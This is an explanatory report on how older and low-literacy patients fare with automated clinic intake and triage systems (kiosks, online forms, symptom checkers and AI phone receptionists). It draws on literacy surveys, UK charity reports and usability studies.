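# Older and Low-Literacy Patients Using Automated Clinical Intake and Triage

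## What automated intake and triage does, and who finds it hard

Automated intake software collects a patient's identity, reason for contact and symptoms before staff get involved. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and who should provide it. Receptionists and nurses have traditionally done both jobs, but many clinics now use a touchscreen, a web form, a symptom-checking program or a conversational AI for some or all of the work. The change is hardest for older people and for people of any age who have difficulty reading or writing, two groups that overlap less than one might expect.

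### The job at the front desk

When someone phones a clinic, the receptionist works out who is calling, usually by matching a name and date of birth to a record, and notes the reason for the call. The receptionist also listens for red flags, which are symptoms or facts that signal possible serious illness and call for urgent care, such as crushing chest pain or sudden weakness down one side. In some clinics the receptionist then follows a protocol to decide how soon the patient needs help and from whom; in others a nurse or doctor reads the note and decides. The recommended course of action, such as self-care, a routine appointment or an ambulance, is called the disposition. If it is an appointment, the receptionist books it.

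Much of the work of intake is never written down. A receptionist repeats a question when the caller goes quiet, notices that the caller is short of breath, and gets the date of birth from the caller's daughter in the background. Software has to get the same information from what the patient taps, types or says, and it tends to miss whatever the patient leaves out.

Clinics automate mainly because more patients ring than staff can answer. Telecompaper's *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices* reports that the telecoms firm Wavenet sells an AI phone receptionist to GP practices (the UK's family-doctor clinics) as a way to manage high call volumes. *Making AI work for GPs and patients*, an episode of The Healthcare Today Podcast with the data scientist Niels Peek and the Salford GP Ben Brown, also starts from rising demand and a shortage of staff. Peek and Brown discuss a side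 effect of online forms, which most English practices now offer. Dozens of requests can arrive at once, and somebody has to find the urgent ones.

### Four kinds of system

A kiosk is a touchscreen in the clinic or emergency department. Patients use it on arrival to confirm their name and date of birth, and sometimes to answer questions about symptoms. Staff receive a notice that the patient has arrived, along with any answers. Because the kiosk is in a waiting room, a patient who gets stuck can often find someone to ask.

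Patients using an online consultation form contact the clinic through a website or app, usually from home, by ticking boxes and describing the problem in a text field. Staff read the request later, perhaps within minutes or the next working day, so nobody is there to notice if a patient misunderstands a question.

A symptom checker is a program that asks about symptoms and returns possible causes, a recommended level of care, or both. One example is Ada, the app studied in *Exploring Laypersons’ Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App*. Staff often receive nothing from a stand-alone checker, so the patient has to read the advice, believe it and carry it out. According to the same study, evidence on whether these apps prompt people to seek care is limited and partly conflicting.

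An LLM intake agent uses a large language model to interview the patient in free conversation, by text or voice, and bases its follow-up questions on earlier answers. The version now spreading through general practice is the AI phone receptionist, which answers the clinic's calls, asks questions and passes a written request to staff. Patients may never see a screen, which helps those who read poorly, but they have normally not checked the request that staff receive.

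Whether the software only takes a message or also rates urgency matters more for safety than the type of system. If it only takes a message, the patient's account joins a queue and a person decides what to do. A misunderstanding may cause hours of delay, but whoever reads the request has a chance to spot it. If the software also rates urgency, its rating determines the order in which staff read requests, or whether they see a request at all. The dangerous mistake is then under-triage, rating a case as less urgent than it is. Over-triage, the opposite error, uses up appointments and sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

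A product's name does not show which of these a clinic has bought. Wavenet's receptionist asks triage questions, but according to Telecompaper it puts the answers in the practice's workflow for staff to review. A plain web form may contain one built-in rule that tells patients who tick "chest pain" to call an ambulance. A clinic can also add rating later without changing the form patients see. Brown leads a research project on this use, in which AI helps practices prioritise urgent requests.

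### Error, abandonment and exclusion

Doreen, an invented patient, is 79, left school at 14 and wakes with tightness across her chest. Her clinic wants patients to use its online form. She completes it, but none of the options mentions tightness, so she ticks "indigestion". This is an error, meaning that the clinic receives the request but its contents lead staff or software towards the wrong decision.

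If the form requires the name and dose of every medicine, Doreen may go to the kitchen for her tablets, find that the page has timed out, and decide to see how she feels tomorrow. Abandonment means starting an automated process, as she did, and leaving before the request reaches anyone who can act on it. If the site sends a login code by text message and Doreen has only a landline, she cannot start. This kind of exclusion can result from a missing device or connection, a lack of skill or confidence, or a design that does not suit the patient's sight, hearing or dexterity.

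Some of these three problems are easier for a clinic to see than others. An error stays in the record, where a later review can catch it. Abandonment may appear in the software's logs as an unfinished session. Exclusion usually leaves no trace, because nobody logs the people who never begin. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. For example, compulsory questions reduce gaps in the record but probably make more people quit.

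The same fault can also lead to different outcomes for different patients. *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that EMMA, an AI phone receptionist meant to shorten phone waits in Rotherham, South Yorkshire, could not reliably process Yorkshire accents, and patients ended up going to the practice in person. Landymore's *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (2026) describes UK patients who skipped the doctor altogether when an AI receptionist could not understand them. These are press accounts of complaints, so they show that this happens but not how often.

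### Reading, health literacy and digital skill

Doreen's difficulty with the form could come from weak reading, not knowing which symptoms matter, or unfamiliarity with websites. Researchers measure these as separate abilities.

The evidence is best for reading, because a large international survey tests it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, last ran its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) in 31 countries in 2022–23. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* defines literacy as the ability to find, understand, judge and reflect on written texts to achieve one's goals. A trained interviewer supervises while each person works through tasks on a tablet. Anyone who fails a short opening test gets only very easy tasks, such as making sense of a single sentence. Scores fall into bands from below Level 1 up to Level 5. Adults at or below Level 1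 typically struggle to find one plainly stated fact in a short text, follow simple instructions or fill out a basic form, which are roughly the skills an online consultation form requires.

In the first round of the OECD's adult skills test, about a quarter of respondents took a paper version because they lacked the skills to use a laptop or were reluctant to use one. For the second round, the OECD switched to tablets with a simple interface and a tutorial on tapping and dragging. According to the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*, these changes allowed all respondents to work on screen. However, respondents had an interviewer beside them, which patients at a kiosk may not have.

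Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information, and most surveys measure it by asking people about themselves. Germany's national survey, reported in *Health Literacy in Times of Societal Uncertainty* (Schaeffer, Griese and colleagues, 2025), used a 47-item questionnaire on how people manage health information, scored the answers from 0 to 100, and counted anyone with a score up to 66.67 as having low health literacy. Health literacy can also be measured with a task, as in the Newest Vital Sign, where people read a nutrition label and answer questions about it.

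Self-ratings and tests of literacy can identify different people. In *Identification of low health and cancer literacy in oncology patients*, Hyatt, Drosdowsky and colleagues (2021) had volunteers read two short screening tools aloud to 345 patients at a Melbourne cancer hospital. One was a self-rating covering tasks such as completing medical forms, and the other was a six-question test of cancer knowledge. Of the patients who failed the test, 58% scored as "adequate" on the self-rating. The researchers concluded that screening with these tools was not useful in their clinic. A clinic that uses a quick question at registration to find low-literacy patients is likely to miss many of them.

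Among the Melbourne patients, doubts about reading also did not always go with inadequate health literacy. Of the 34 patients who had reservations about their own reading, 11 rated as adequate in health literacy, and of the 37 whose health literacy was inadequate, 21 had no reservations about their reading. These are small numbers from one hospital, and patients judged their own reading. Still, the distinction fits common sense, since a retired nurse with failing literacy in a second language and a fluent reader who has never heard of sepsis would have different problems with the same form.

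Health research usually treats digital skill as digital health literacy, commonly measured with eHEALS, a short questionnaire on which people rate their own ability to find and use health information online. *Mobile Health App Acceptance in Japan’s Aging Society* reports that average scores fall with age, from 24.4 at ages 28–37 to 21.0 at 78 and over. The spread within each age group is around six points, larger than the difference between the groups' averages. Among older people, scores may differ more by health than by age. In *Sociodigital Determinants of eHealth Literacy and Related Impact on Health Outcomes*, which covers 434 older Koreans, those who called themselves very healthy averaged 22.2 and those who called themselves unhealthy averaged 11.6. If that holds elsewhere, the older people most likely to need a clinic are also the least prepared to use its website.

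### How common low literacy is

In England, 18% of adults read at or below Level 1, compared with an OECD average of 26%, according to NFER's *Key insights from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) in England*. In the United States, the share rose from 18% in 2012 to 27% in 2023, according to the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025). The brochure's age breakdown implies that about 32% of Americans aged 55 to 65 have low literacy, compared with about 25% of those aged 16 to 24.

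Older adults read less well on average, but the gap is modest, and many people with low literacy are young. About 35% of low-literacy Americans are under 35, while 25% are 55 to 65. Most (69%) are native English speakers, 59% have a job and 21% have some education beyond secondary school, so a receptionist would have little reason to suspect that they read poorly. England's low-skilled population is older. *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 (PIAAC)* (Kuhn, del Pozo Segura and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of adults there with low literacy or numeracy are 45 or over, and that the share of under-25s with low literacy has almost halved since 2012.

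PIAAC does not test anyone over 65, so these figures leave out most of the patients a clinic would consider older. There is reason to expect lower scores in that group. When the OECD compared the same birth cohorts across the two rounds, older adults' literacy scores had fallen by more than 20 points in nearly half of the countries.

Health literacy surveys cover people over 65, but their results conflict. Germany has the survey by Schaeffer and colleagues and two from 2024, one by Jordan and Löbl (2026), *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany*, and one by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025). *Health literacy in Korea* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) analyses that country's first nationwide assessment. *Sociodemographic disparities in health literacy among American adults* (Yu, Altares and colleagues, 2025) reports results from an online sample in the United States that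 took the Newest Vital Sign.

| Survey | Sample and method | Low health literacy, all adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Germany, 2,648 people, self-rating in face-to-face interviews | 55.7% | 62.8% at 65 and over |
| Jordan and Löbl | Germany, 26,817 panel members, self-rating | about 81% | Among women, the share tends to fall with age up to 65–79 |
| TUM | Germany, 2,000 adults | 75.8% | Over-60s generally score better than younger groups |
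| Choi and colleagues | Korea, 5,906 people, self-rating | 39.6% | 59.7% at 65 and over |
| Yu and colleagues | United States, 2,829 people online, performance test | over 60% | Best scores at 65 and over |

The three German surveys took place within about a year of one another, so the gap between 56% and 81% must come largely from differences in method. It seems unwise to rely on any single national percentage. Comparisons within one survey are safer but also have weaknesses. Older people who take part in online surveys are probably unusually comfortable with screens and text, which may explain the American result. Self-rating probably also overstates older people's health literacy. The Korean team added questions that tested knowledge. People who scored as having adequate health literacy answered about 70% of these correctly overall, but those among them aged 65 or older answered only about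 40% correctly. A systematic review, *Health literacy in healthy adults*, found lower scores among both younger adults and over-65s than among the middle-aged, and no agreed gold standard for measuring health literacy.

Health literacy is more consistently linked to schooling than to age. In the Korean survey, 32.2% of over-65s with no more than a middle school education had adequate health literacy, compared with 59.7% of over-65s who had finished high school. Among under-65s who had gone no further than high school, the figure was slightly lower, at 57.0%. In Germany, low health literacy is more common among people with low social status (73.3%) or low education (71.1%) than among people aged 65 or over.

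Limited health literacy also affects people before retirement. Among 942 middle-aged primary care patients in Chicago, 13.2% had low and 19.3% marginal health literacy, according to HealthDay's *Limited health literacy common in middle aged primary care patients* (2026). "Middle-aged adults become older adults," the study's lead author, Abigail Vogeley, says in Northwestern University's *One in three middle aged adults struggle with basic everyday health tasks* (2026).

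Population percentages may also understate the share of intake system users who find health information hard to handle, because these people tend to use care more often. In the German survey, 24.0% of people with inadequate health literacy had visited a GP six or more times in the past year, compared with 9.8% of those with excellent health literacy. Their use of emergency services over two years was also higher, at 30.7% against 17.0%.

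### Separating age from health literacy

The studies that measure both age and health literacy suggest that age is a poor stand-in for health literacy, even though older people score lower in several of these surveys.

Alger, Rahman and Schmitter-Edgecombe, in *Predictors of Accuracy on an Online Health Information Search Task*, asked 189 adults with an average age of 69 to answer five health questions by searching the web. People aged 70 and over were less accurate than those aged 50 to 69, and also had lower health literacy. But age was the only significant predictor of accuracy in a statistical model that also included health literacy, confidence, a cognitive screening score and the credibility of the websites people used. Age uniquely explained only 2.4% of the variation in accuracy.

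Two things limit how far this study applies to clinics. The participants had nearly 17 years of education on average, so probably few had health literacy low enough for an effect to show. Searching for an answer is also a different task from reporting one's own symptoms. Among well-educated older people, age seems to matter for reasons that a health literacy score does not capture. The study could not show whether health literacy matters among less educated people.

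*Age-Related Patterns in Health Literacy and Health Information–Seeking Behavior* (Kwon and Kwon, 2026) analysed a survey of 7,910 Korean adults and found that people with higher health literacy were more likely to look for health information if they were 45 or over, but not if they were 19 to 44. Average health literacy scores fell from 14.1 out of 16 in the youngest group to 8.3 at 65 and over. Half of the oldest group had no more than elementary schooling, compared with almost nobody in the youngest. As Kwon and Kwon point out, a survey taken at one time cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of being born in a particular decade. Future 75-year-olds will do better than today's if schooling explains much of the gap, but not if ageing explains it. The OECD found that older cohorts lost reading skill over the years, which is some evidence that schooling does not explain the whole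 gap.

Older people can be less likely to use these tools even where education makes no visible difference. *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom* found that the odds of having used a symptom checker were about a fifth as high for people over 65 as for 18-to-25-year-olds, after adjustment for education, disability and long-term illness. The estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 0.22, plausible range 0.06 to 0.78). Distrust may be part of the reason. In the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging in early 2024, 74% of Americans aged 50 and over said they would have very little or no trust in health information generated by AI.

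### Sight, hearing, hands, memory, speech and language

Age also brings physical and cognitive changes that no literacy score records, and each of them interferes with a different kind of system.

Poor sight makes small or pale text unreadable, and glare can make a kiosk unusable for a patient who manages well on a tablet at home. Enlarging the text helps, unless it pushes the "next" button off the screen. Hearing loss doesn't affect use of a web form but can make a phone call impossible to follow, because the patient can't lip-read and the phone line removes some of the sound that distinguishes consonants. Arthritis or a tremor causes double taps and missed buttons on a touchscreen and slows typing until the page times out, though the same patients can hold a phone without trouble.

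Poor memory makes both phone calls and forms difficult, though phone calls are usually harder. Callers must remember the spoken options while they decide, whereas a form keeps its options in view. Poor memory can also make answers inaccurate, since most intake depends on when a symptom began and which medicines the patient takes. A person with dementia may complete every field easily and still give wrong answers.

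Speech problems after a stroke, or the quiet voice that often comes with Parkinson's disease, make voice agents hard to use. Typing may avoid the problem, but not if the stroke has caused aphasia, a language impairment that commonly affects reading and writing too. As the complaints from Rotherham show, callers with no impairment can have the same difficulty because of a local accent.

Patients using a second language are another distinct group. Among the cancer patients in Melbourne, 35% of those whose first language was not English had inadequate health literacy on the self-rating, compared with 10% of native speakers. Some of that gap surely reflects the language of the questions. The OECD's survey offers a short interview in 43 languages to people who cannot take the main test. Of those who needed it, 91% were born abroad, and 31% had a post-secondary qualification. Such a patient may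 be able to describe a symptom precisely in Polish or Tigrinya but be unable to complete an English form that a weak native reader could just about finish.

Age alone is a poor guide to how far any of this applies to a given older patient. In the survey by Kwon and Kwon, health literacy scores were lower at 65 and over and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points against 2.94 among the youngest adults. A clinic's list of over-75s will include people who book online easily and people who have never sent a text message. Patients with more than one difficulty are the hardest cases. Someone who hears badly but types fluently can use the form, and someone who cannot read but hears well can use the phone agent, but a patient with both poor hearing and weak reading may be able to use neither.

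## Getting as far as the first question

The login code that Doreen could not receive on a landline is one of several things a patient needs before an online system asks about symptoms. The patient has to know the route exists, have a device and a connection, hold an account and manage to log in, follow a link that works, and arrive while the form is open. If each of six steps independently stopped 5% of patients, about a quarter would never see the first question. The same people tend to fail at several steps, so the total loss is probably smaller, but fixing one step may leave them stuck at the next.

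A kiosk supplies the device and the connection, but the patient has to travel to it. A patient needs only a phone to use an AI phone receptionist. Online forms require the most from patients. Most of the evidence on these forms comes from English general practice, where their use has grown quickly. The Health Foundation's *Beyond the '8am scramble'* (2026) reports that 31% of patients last contacted their practice online, up from 17% in 2024, while the share who phoned fell from 68% to 54%.

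### Knowing the route exists

Healthwatch Southend, a local patient watchdog, heard from 326 residents about making a GP appointment. Only about a third were clear that their practice encouraged online requests, and some were unsure how to get an appointment at all.

Patients may also not know that they can still phone or walk in. According to Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026), organisations often publicise their offline routes poorly, and sometimes only online. The charity interviewed David, who is 73 and has no email address or computer. When he rang his GP, he heard a long recorded message about doing triage by computer before he got the option to speak to someone. A caller who hung up halfway through could reasonably have concluded that the practice no longer took requests by phone.

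Such messages are likely to become more common. In the London borough of Islington, more than half of GP practices now run "total digital triage", according to LOTI's *Empowering digitally excluded Londoners in the era of digital-first healthcare*. These practices put every request through a digital sorting process before offering an appointment.

### A device and a connection

In England, 75% of people aged 75 to 79 use the internet at home, compared with 59% of those aged 80 to 84 and 41% of those aged 85 and over. These figures come from a 2023–24 government survey cited in *Care on Hold* by Re-engage, a charity that supports lonely and isolated people aged 75 and over.

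A minister told Parliament that 13% of over-65s had no home internet in 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology* (2026), while Re-engage cites a 2024 figure of 20% from the comparison site Uswitch. Uswitch also found that another 7% had a connection but did not use it. Figures for everyone over 65 don't show how steeply use falls after 80 or how many people have a connection but barely use it. In London, around 270,000 people have no internet access and a further two million have very limited digital engagement, according to Demos' *Fair Access to Healthcare in a Digital World* (2026).

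Re-engage surveyed older people across the UK about GP access in spring 2025 and received 926 responses, from members of the public as well as people who use its services. Seventy percent of respondents said they did not have the equipment and knowledge to book a GP appointment online without help. The question combines equipment and knowledge, so the result does not distinguish people who own a tablet but are afraid of it from people who own no device.

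The respondents also chose to take part, and people who had struggled had more reason to do so, so the 70% describes these 926 people and is not an estimate for older people in general. Like the press complaints about AI receptionists, the survey is better at showing what goes wrong than how often, and respondents describe failures that the writers of a national questionnaire would not think to ask about. Selection could also have lowered the figure. Re-engage points out that it hears only from people already in touch with a charity, so the most isolated patients are probably missing.

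National data suggest that the 70% may be roughly right for the oldest patients. Age UK analysed 2023–24 data from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, which interviews a representative sample of people aged 50 and over every two years. It found that 55% of people aged 65 to 74 managed some of their healthcare online, for example by making an appointment, compared with 41% of those aged 75 to 84 and 24% of those aged 85 and over. Some of the others could do so but prefer not to, so these figures do not show how many people are unable to.

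Age UK's main argument is that dividing older people into "online" and "offline" is misleading. The charity sorts over-65s in England into four groups by how often they use the internet, where, on what devices and for what purposes.

| Age UK's group | Share of over-65s | How they use the internet | Manage healthcare online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally included | 15% | Daily or almost daily, nearly always on a smartphone and another device | 100% |
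| Partially included | 47% | Daily or nearly so, but only 44% use it on the move | 56% |
| Partially excluded | 25% | 87% at least weekly, and 66% have help some or all of the time | 23% |
| Digitally excluded | 13% | Never | None |

The two middle groups make up 72% of over-65s. A clinic that asked "do you use the internet?" would record nearly all of them as online, yet many have never used it for healthcare. Some patients who could complete a form at home would not manage it on a phone in a hospital corridor.

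The 15% in the top group had all used email, managed their money and healthcare, and looked up government services online in the previous three months. Someone who had not done all of these things could still send a clinic a request. Across all four groups, 47% of over-65s manage healthcare online, which is a more useful figure for a clinic planning an online form.

Among people who never go online, 49% told interviewers that their IT skills were not good enough, 30% did not trust the internet with their data or feared fraud, and 24% saw no reason to use it. Only 12% mentioned poor equipment and 11% the cost, so lending out tablets would not be enough for most of this group.

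Patients who own a device may still struggle to use it. Ada, an 80-year-old in Kent whom Re-engage interviewed, has an iPad but finds it very difficult to use because of dyslexia and severe arthritis, for which she has had seven operations on her hands. A friend books her appointments online. Ada says that without the friend she would have to spend £13 on a taxi to the surgery and back just to make a booking.

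### An account and a login

Bill is 81 and lives in north-west England. In early October 2025 he went to his GP surgery in the middle of the week, during its advertised hours, and asked for an appointment. Staff told him he could not book one face to face. His daughter went in to check, and staff told her that he could fill out a form online or phone an automated service and give his details to a computer.

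At home, Bill and his daughter tried the NHS App, England's national health app, without success. They went to the surgery's website, where Bill had to create a new account for the booking platform and link his NHS account to it, but the link did not work. Setting up the account, answering the questionnaires and submitting the request took the two of them nearly an hour. "If I had to do it myself, I'd have given up," Bill told Re-engage.

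Some of that hour went on the questions themselves, and a campaigning charity will tend to pick a striking story. But Bill was not an especially weak user, as his daughter describes him as relatively digitally savvy and in good health. User accounts caused much of the trouble, and younger people get stuck on them too.

For *Supporting patients to use online services in general practice* (Newbould, Bryce and colleagues, 2025), three researchers spent 45 to 76 hours in each of eight English practices in 2021–22, watching how staff helped patients and interviewing 69 people. Every practice used more than one online system, for example one for consultations and another for prescriptions, and the systems often did not work together. A woman aged 45 to 54 described trying repeatedly to register while her phone battery ran down. A parent came to the desk because the app showed their eight-year-old's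 record but not their own. After the receptionist unlinked and relinked the account, the parent could see their own record, but only through the child's.

Receptionists can do even less about the NHS App, because practices do not control it. A patient who cannot log in may find that nobody at the surgery can fix the fault, so the number of separate accounts a patient needs may matter as much as how easy each one is to use. Newbould and colleagues suggest that practices avoid running several platforms at once.

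### A working link and an open form

Patients who worry about scams may not open a link that a clinic texts them. Vincent, a 92-year-old Londoner in Age UK's report, owns a mobile phone but does not answer messages in case they are scams. Instead, he shows them to his son the next time they meet. If his surgery texted him a link to a form, he might not act on it for days. Banks and charities warn older people about unexpected links, so this caution is reasonable.

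Some practices also used to close their online forms once the day's requests reached the number staff could handle, which had much the same effect as an engaged phone line. Since October 2025, practices in England have had to keep the forms open throughout normal working hours. Healthwatch Surrey's *Bridging the digital divide*, based on conversations with 90 residents in summer 2025 and early 2026, found that nearly a quarter still said forms were not always available when they expected. Some of them may have tried in the evening, when the rule does not apply. Many wanted to be able to send a request at any hour, even if staff did not read it until morning.

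Access seems to have improved nationally since the rule came in. Healthwatch's *Our response to GP Patient Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 58% of people found it easy to contact their practice through its website, up from 51% a year earlier. The GP Patient Survey invites a random sample of patients and weights the answers, so it is a much better guide than a charity's survey to how common an experience is.

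Ipsos' *GP Patient Survey 2026* (2026) still provides little information about people who never get started. The results on ease of use exclude anyone who answered "I haven't tried", and about 353,000 of the roughly 650,000 participants rated the website. Patients who give up on online contact altogether aren't counted, which can raise the percentage who find it easy. Only 22% of the people invited replied, 86.5% of them online. Ipsos offers a paper questionnaire and a telephone helpline, but people who struggle to read are probably less likely to respond at all.

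### Who gets help

Many of these failures would be minor if someone sat with the patient for ten minutes. Winder, Abel and colleagues (2024) studied how often that happens by sending questionnaires to 500 practices in England and to 12,822 patients at 62 practices. Of the 156 practices that replied, most relied on posters, leaflets and text messages, and few offered active help such as a tablet to use in the surgery. About nine in ten said staff helped patients when they needed it.

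Of the 3,051 patients who replied, 13% said they had received help to use online services. The chance of receiving help fell sharply with age. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the odds at 85 were 0.08 times the odds at 55 to 64. If 15 in every 100 of the younger group had received help, for example, between one and two in every 100 would have received it at 85. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.36, but even 0.36 would be a large difference.

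The figure does not show that practices refused to help older patients. Some may not have wanted to go online, and some will have asked a relative for help instead of a receptionist. Fewer than a quarter of the invited patients replied, and people who could not manage the questionnaire are likely to be missing from the results.

Newbould and colleagues' observations suggest that staff assumptions also play a part. A senior receptionist told them that elderly patients either could not use online services or were not interested. Staff tended to assume that a patient who could not manage would have a relative who could, and practices often expected younger colleagues to help because of their age, whether or not they had any training. In Winder and Abel's survey, 73% of practices agreed that supporting patients was partly their job. In the eight practices the researchers observed, nobody in particular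 had the task and it fell to reception.

Patients from ethnic minorities and those whose first language was not English were more likely than others to know about help and to receive it. This suggests that practices can direct help to a group when staff recognise the need, but low literacy is much harder to recognise. In the GP Patient Survey, 13% of people who have difficulty seeing, hearing, speaking, reading or understanding speech said their practice never or almost never helped them communicate or understand information about their care, up from 11% the year before.

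Relatives help many of the patients who cannot get online themselves. More than 2.2 million UK adults depend on someone else to go online for them, according to Good Things Foundation's *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age*. But some patients have nobody to ask, and others would rather not ask. Rose, a 92-year-old who spoke to Re-engage, does not want relatives to book her appointments because she values her independence and confidentiality. A patient may also leave out an embarrassing symptom if a grandson is typing.

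Practices can avoid this by helping patients with the forms. Cynthia, who is 90 and entirely offline, told Age UK that staff at her surgery help her fill them out. This gives the clinic a structured request without her having to use a keyboard.

### Whether digital-skills training works

Training seems to work in the narrow sense that it makes older people more skilled and confident. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* (Wale, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies of people aged 60 and over. Most reported gains in skill, confidence or use of technology, including among rural, poorer and housebound participants. The evidence is weak, however. The reviewers rated the three randomised trials as moderate quality and the other 18 studies as low, and the smallest study had five participants.

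The largest of the randomised trials gave 300 older Americans at risk of isolation either PRISM, a computer system for use at home, or a paper notebook with similar content. The PRISM group was more proficient and comfortable with computers after six months and still ahead after a year. In another trial, isolated older people who had two months of one-to-one lessons at home used technology more, but their gain in confidence was small enough to be due to chance. In the third, which tested a three-month programme in rural areas, trained and untrained people used technology at similar rates six months into the trial, and the trained group used it more only later.

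None of this shows that training helps patients get into a clinic's intake system. Wale and colleagues excluded studies in healthcare settings, and video-calling a grandchild is a different skill from linking two accounts while feeling ill. Newbould and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out which kinds of support in general practice work best.

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Age UK volunteers helped older people use the NHS App and other online health services. The charity reports that participants could then reach GP services and order medicines more easily from home, but it gives no comparison group. In its Lincolnshire programme, 87% of learners felt more confident with their devices by the end. About a third of them already used the internet regularly without support when they joined, so not all of them were among the people with the greatest need.

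Research on digital health tools tends to miss people who lack the technology to take part. Paveley, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *What is known about digital literacy, digital inclusion*, reviewed 24 studies of older people having surgery. Six excluded patients without a smartphone or tablet, and four excluded those without email. In a Swedish trial of an app for use after surgery, patients aged 75 and over had about 12 times the odds of not being recruited as those aged 65 to 69, mostly because of technology. A trial that recruits this way can show that an app suits older people who were already able to use it, but not that it suits the others.

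### Routes that are open on paper

GP practices in England are contractually required to let patients contact them by phone or in person as well as online, and officials say they do. Amanda Doyle, NHS England's director for primary care, told Pulse Today that recent changes, including better phone systems and wider use of the NHS App, are giving patients more choice.

Re-engage tested such assurances with Freedom of Information requests to every integrated care board, the bodies that plan and fund local NHS services in England, and to health boards in Scotland and Wales. In England, 79% of the boards replied that practices in their areas offered booking online, by phone and in person. In Scotland, 71% of the boards could not say, mostly because GP practices there are independent contractors that run their own booking. Yet 33% of respondents to Re-engage's survey said that booking in their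 area was online only.

That 33% cannot be typical of practices, because about two-thirds of patients in the 2026 GP Patient Survey had last contacted their practice by phone or in person. Some of Re-engage's respondents may have misunderstood a recorded message or a receptionist's advice. But if patients wrongly believe they can no longer contact the practice by phone, the effect on them is the same as if they couldn't.

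Bill's case suggests another way both accounts can be true. His local board told Re-engage that 100% of its practices offered booking by phone and in person. Staff turned him away at the desk, which contradicts the board, but they also offered him a phone line answered by an automated system. A board could fairly count that as a phone route, while a patient who wanted to talk to a person would say there was none. Healthwatch Surrey found a milder problem. Most people could use the method they preferred, but some felt that their practice was pushing them online.

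Patients can also fail to get an appointment through a phone line answered by staff. Doris, a 95-year-old in Hastings, told Re-engage that she rings at 8am as instructed and finds that the appointments have already gone. Staff suggest that she come to the surgery, but she cannot get there. Her practice also has an online route, but she has no internet.

### Patients for whom online access is easier

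Many patients, including some very old ones, would be worse off without online access. Trevor, an 85-year-old engineer in Age UK's report, orders his prescriptions and requests appointments through an app, which he says makes life a lot easier. Some people with hearing loss told Healthwatch Surrey that online forms were easier than phone or face-to-face conversations. Age UK found that learning to use health services online saved people phone calls and journeys, especially those with mobility problems or caring responsibilities.

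Nearly three-quarters of respondents to Healthwatch Southend's survey said they would find it easier to contact their GP online, though about one in five were unconvinced. In the 2026 GP Patient Survey, 76% of people who last made contact through the NHS App described the contact as good, compared with 72% of those who phoned. This comparison is slightly biased towards the app, because people who expected to struggle with it would have phoned instead.

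Shift workers probably benefit as well, since someone driving a bus at 8am can send a form during a break. A written form gives people using a second language time to look up a word, which a phone call does not, but residents in Surrey whose first language was not English were among those who reported particular difficulty with online services. Much may depend on whether a person reads English better than they speak it.

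Older patients who stay offline may gain indirectly when others move to online forms, because fewer people compete for the phone line. The share of patients who found it easy to get through by phone rose from 50% in 2024 to 57% in 2026, but practices also improved their phone systems over that period, so it is unclear from the survey how much of the gain came from online forms. Patients like Doris would benefit only if practices kept some appointments for callers, because getting through does not help if online requests have already filled the day.

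## Completing kiosks and written forms

After a patient finds the form and logs in, the software asks who the patient is and what is wrong, follows up with more questions, and may show a summary to check before the patient submits the request to staff. Some mistakes stop the patient from continuing, while others let the patient carry on with the wrong information.

### Starting and giving a name

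Patients have to notice a kiosk before they can use it. *Use of Mobile Technologies to Streamline Pretriage Patient Flow* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of kiosks in three busy Shanghai emergency departments during the evening peak. Of the 8,575 people who arrived, 69% registered at a kiosk, and 44% of those did so after an assistant referred them to it.

Patients had to find the right icon among several services on the home screen, and sometimes the previous user had left a session open. They then swiped a health card, but some swiped the wrong side, and sometimes the reader failed. Patients whose card did not work, or who had left it at home, had to type in their details, and assistants saw people hold up the line while they searched.

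On other days, the researchers had patients scan a QR code at the entrance with their own phones instead. Uptake rose to 86%, and assistants had to refer only 9% of users. Older patients elsewhere might not do as well, because the Shanghai patients were 43 on average, the form ran inside WeChat, China's most popular social app, and relatives could do the typing.

*Staff acceptability and patient usability of a self-screening kiosk for atrial fibrillation* (McKenzie, Lowres and colleagues, 2022) reports observations of 22 patients aged over 65 using a kiosk in Australian GP waiting rooms. The kiosk records a 30-second heart trace to look for an irregular rhythm. It first had to scan a QR code on a slip of paper that the receptionist gave each patient, and ten patients needed help with the scan. Some looked for a code on the kiosk to scan with their phone, which is how QR codes work in most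 other places. Twelve needed help finding the instructions, and patients said that having two screens was confusing.

None of the first seven patients finished without help. After the researchers redesigned the station and its instructions, four of the next 15 did. Staff estimated that helping one patient took a receptionist about two minutes, and in busy periods receptionists sometimes didn't offer the slips. The kiosk has no questions about symptoms, so the results apply only to starting a session and following instructions.

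### Choosing a symptom

The most detailed account of what goes wrong next is Savolainen and Kujala's Finnish study, *Testing Two Online Symptom Checkers With Vulnerable Groups*. They recruited 13 people: four aged 75 to 79, four with mild intellectual disabilities and five who spoke Finnish as a second language. Each tried Omaolo and Klinik Access, the two most widely used symptom checkers in Finnish public primary care. Both programs rate urgency and can send the patient's answers to a health centre.

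Participants used their own computers while a researcher watched by video call. They read a short description of an illness, such as back pain or meningitis, imagined having it, and said what they were thinking as they worked. The researchers identified 65 usability problems, 36 in Omaolo and 29 in Klinik Access. Most affected all three groups.

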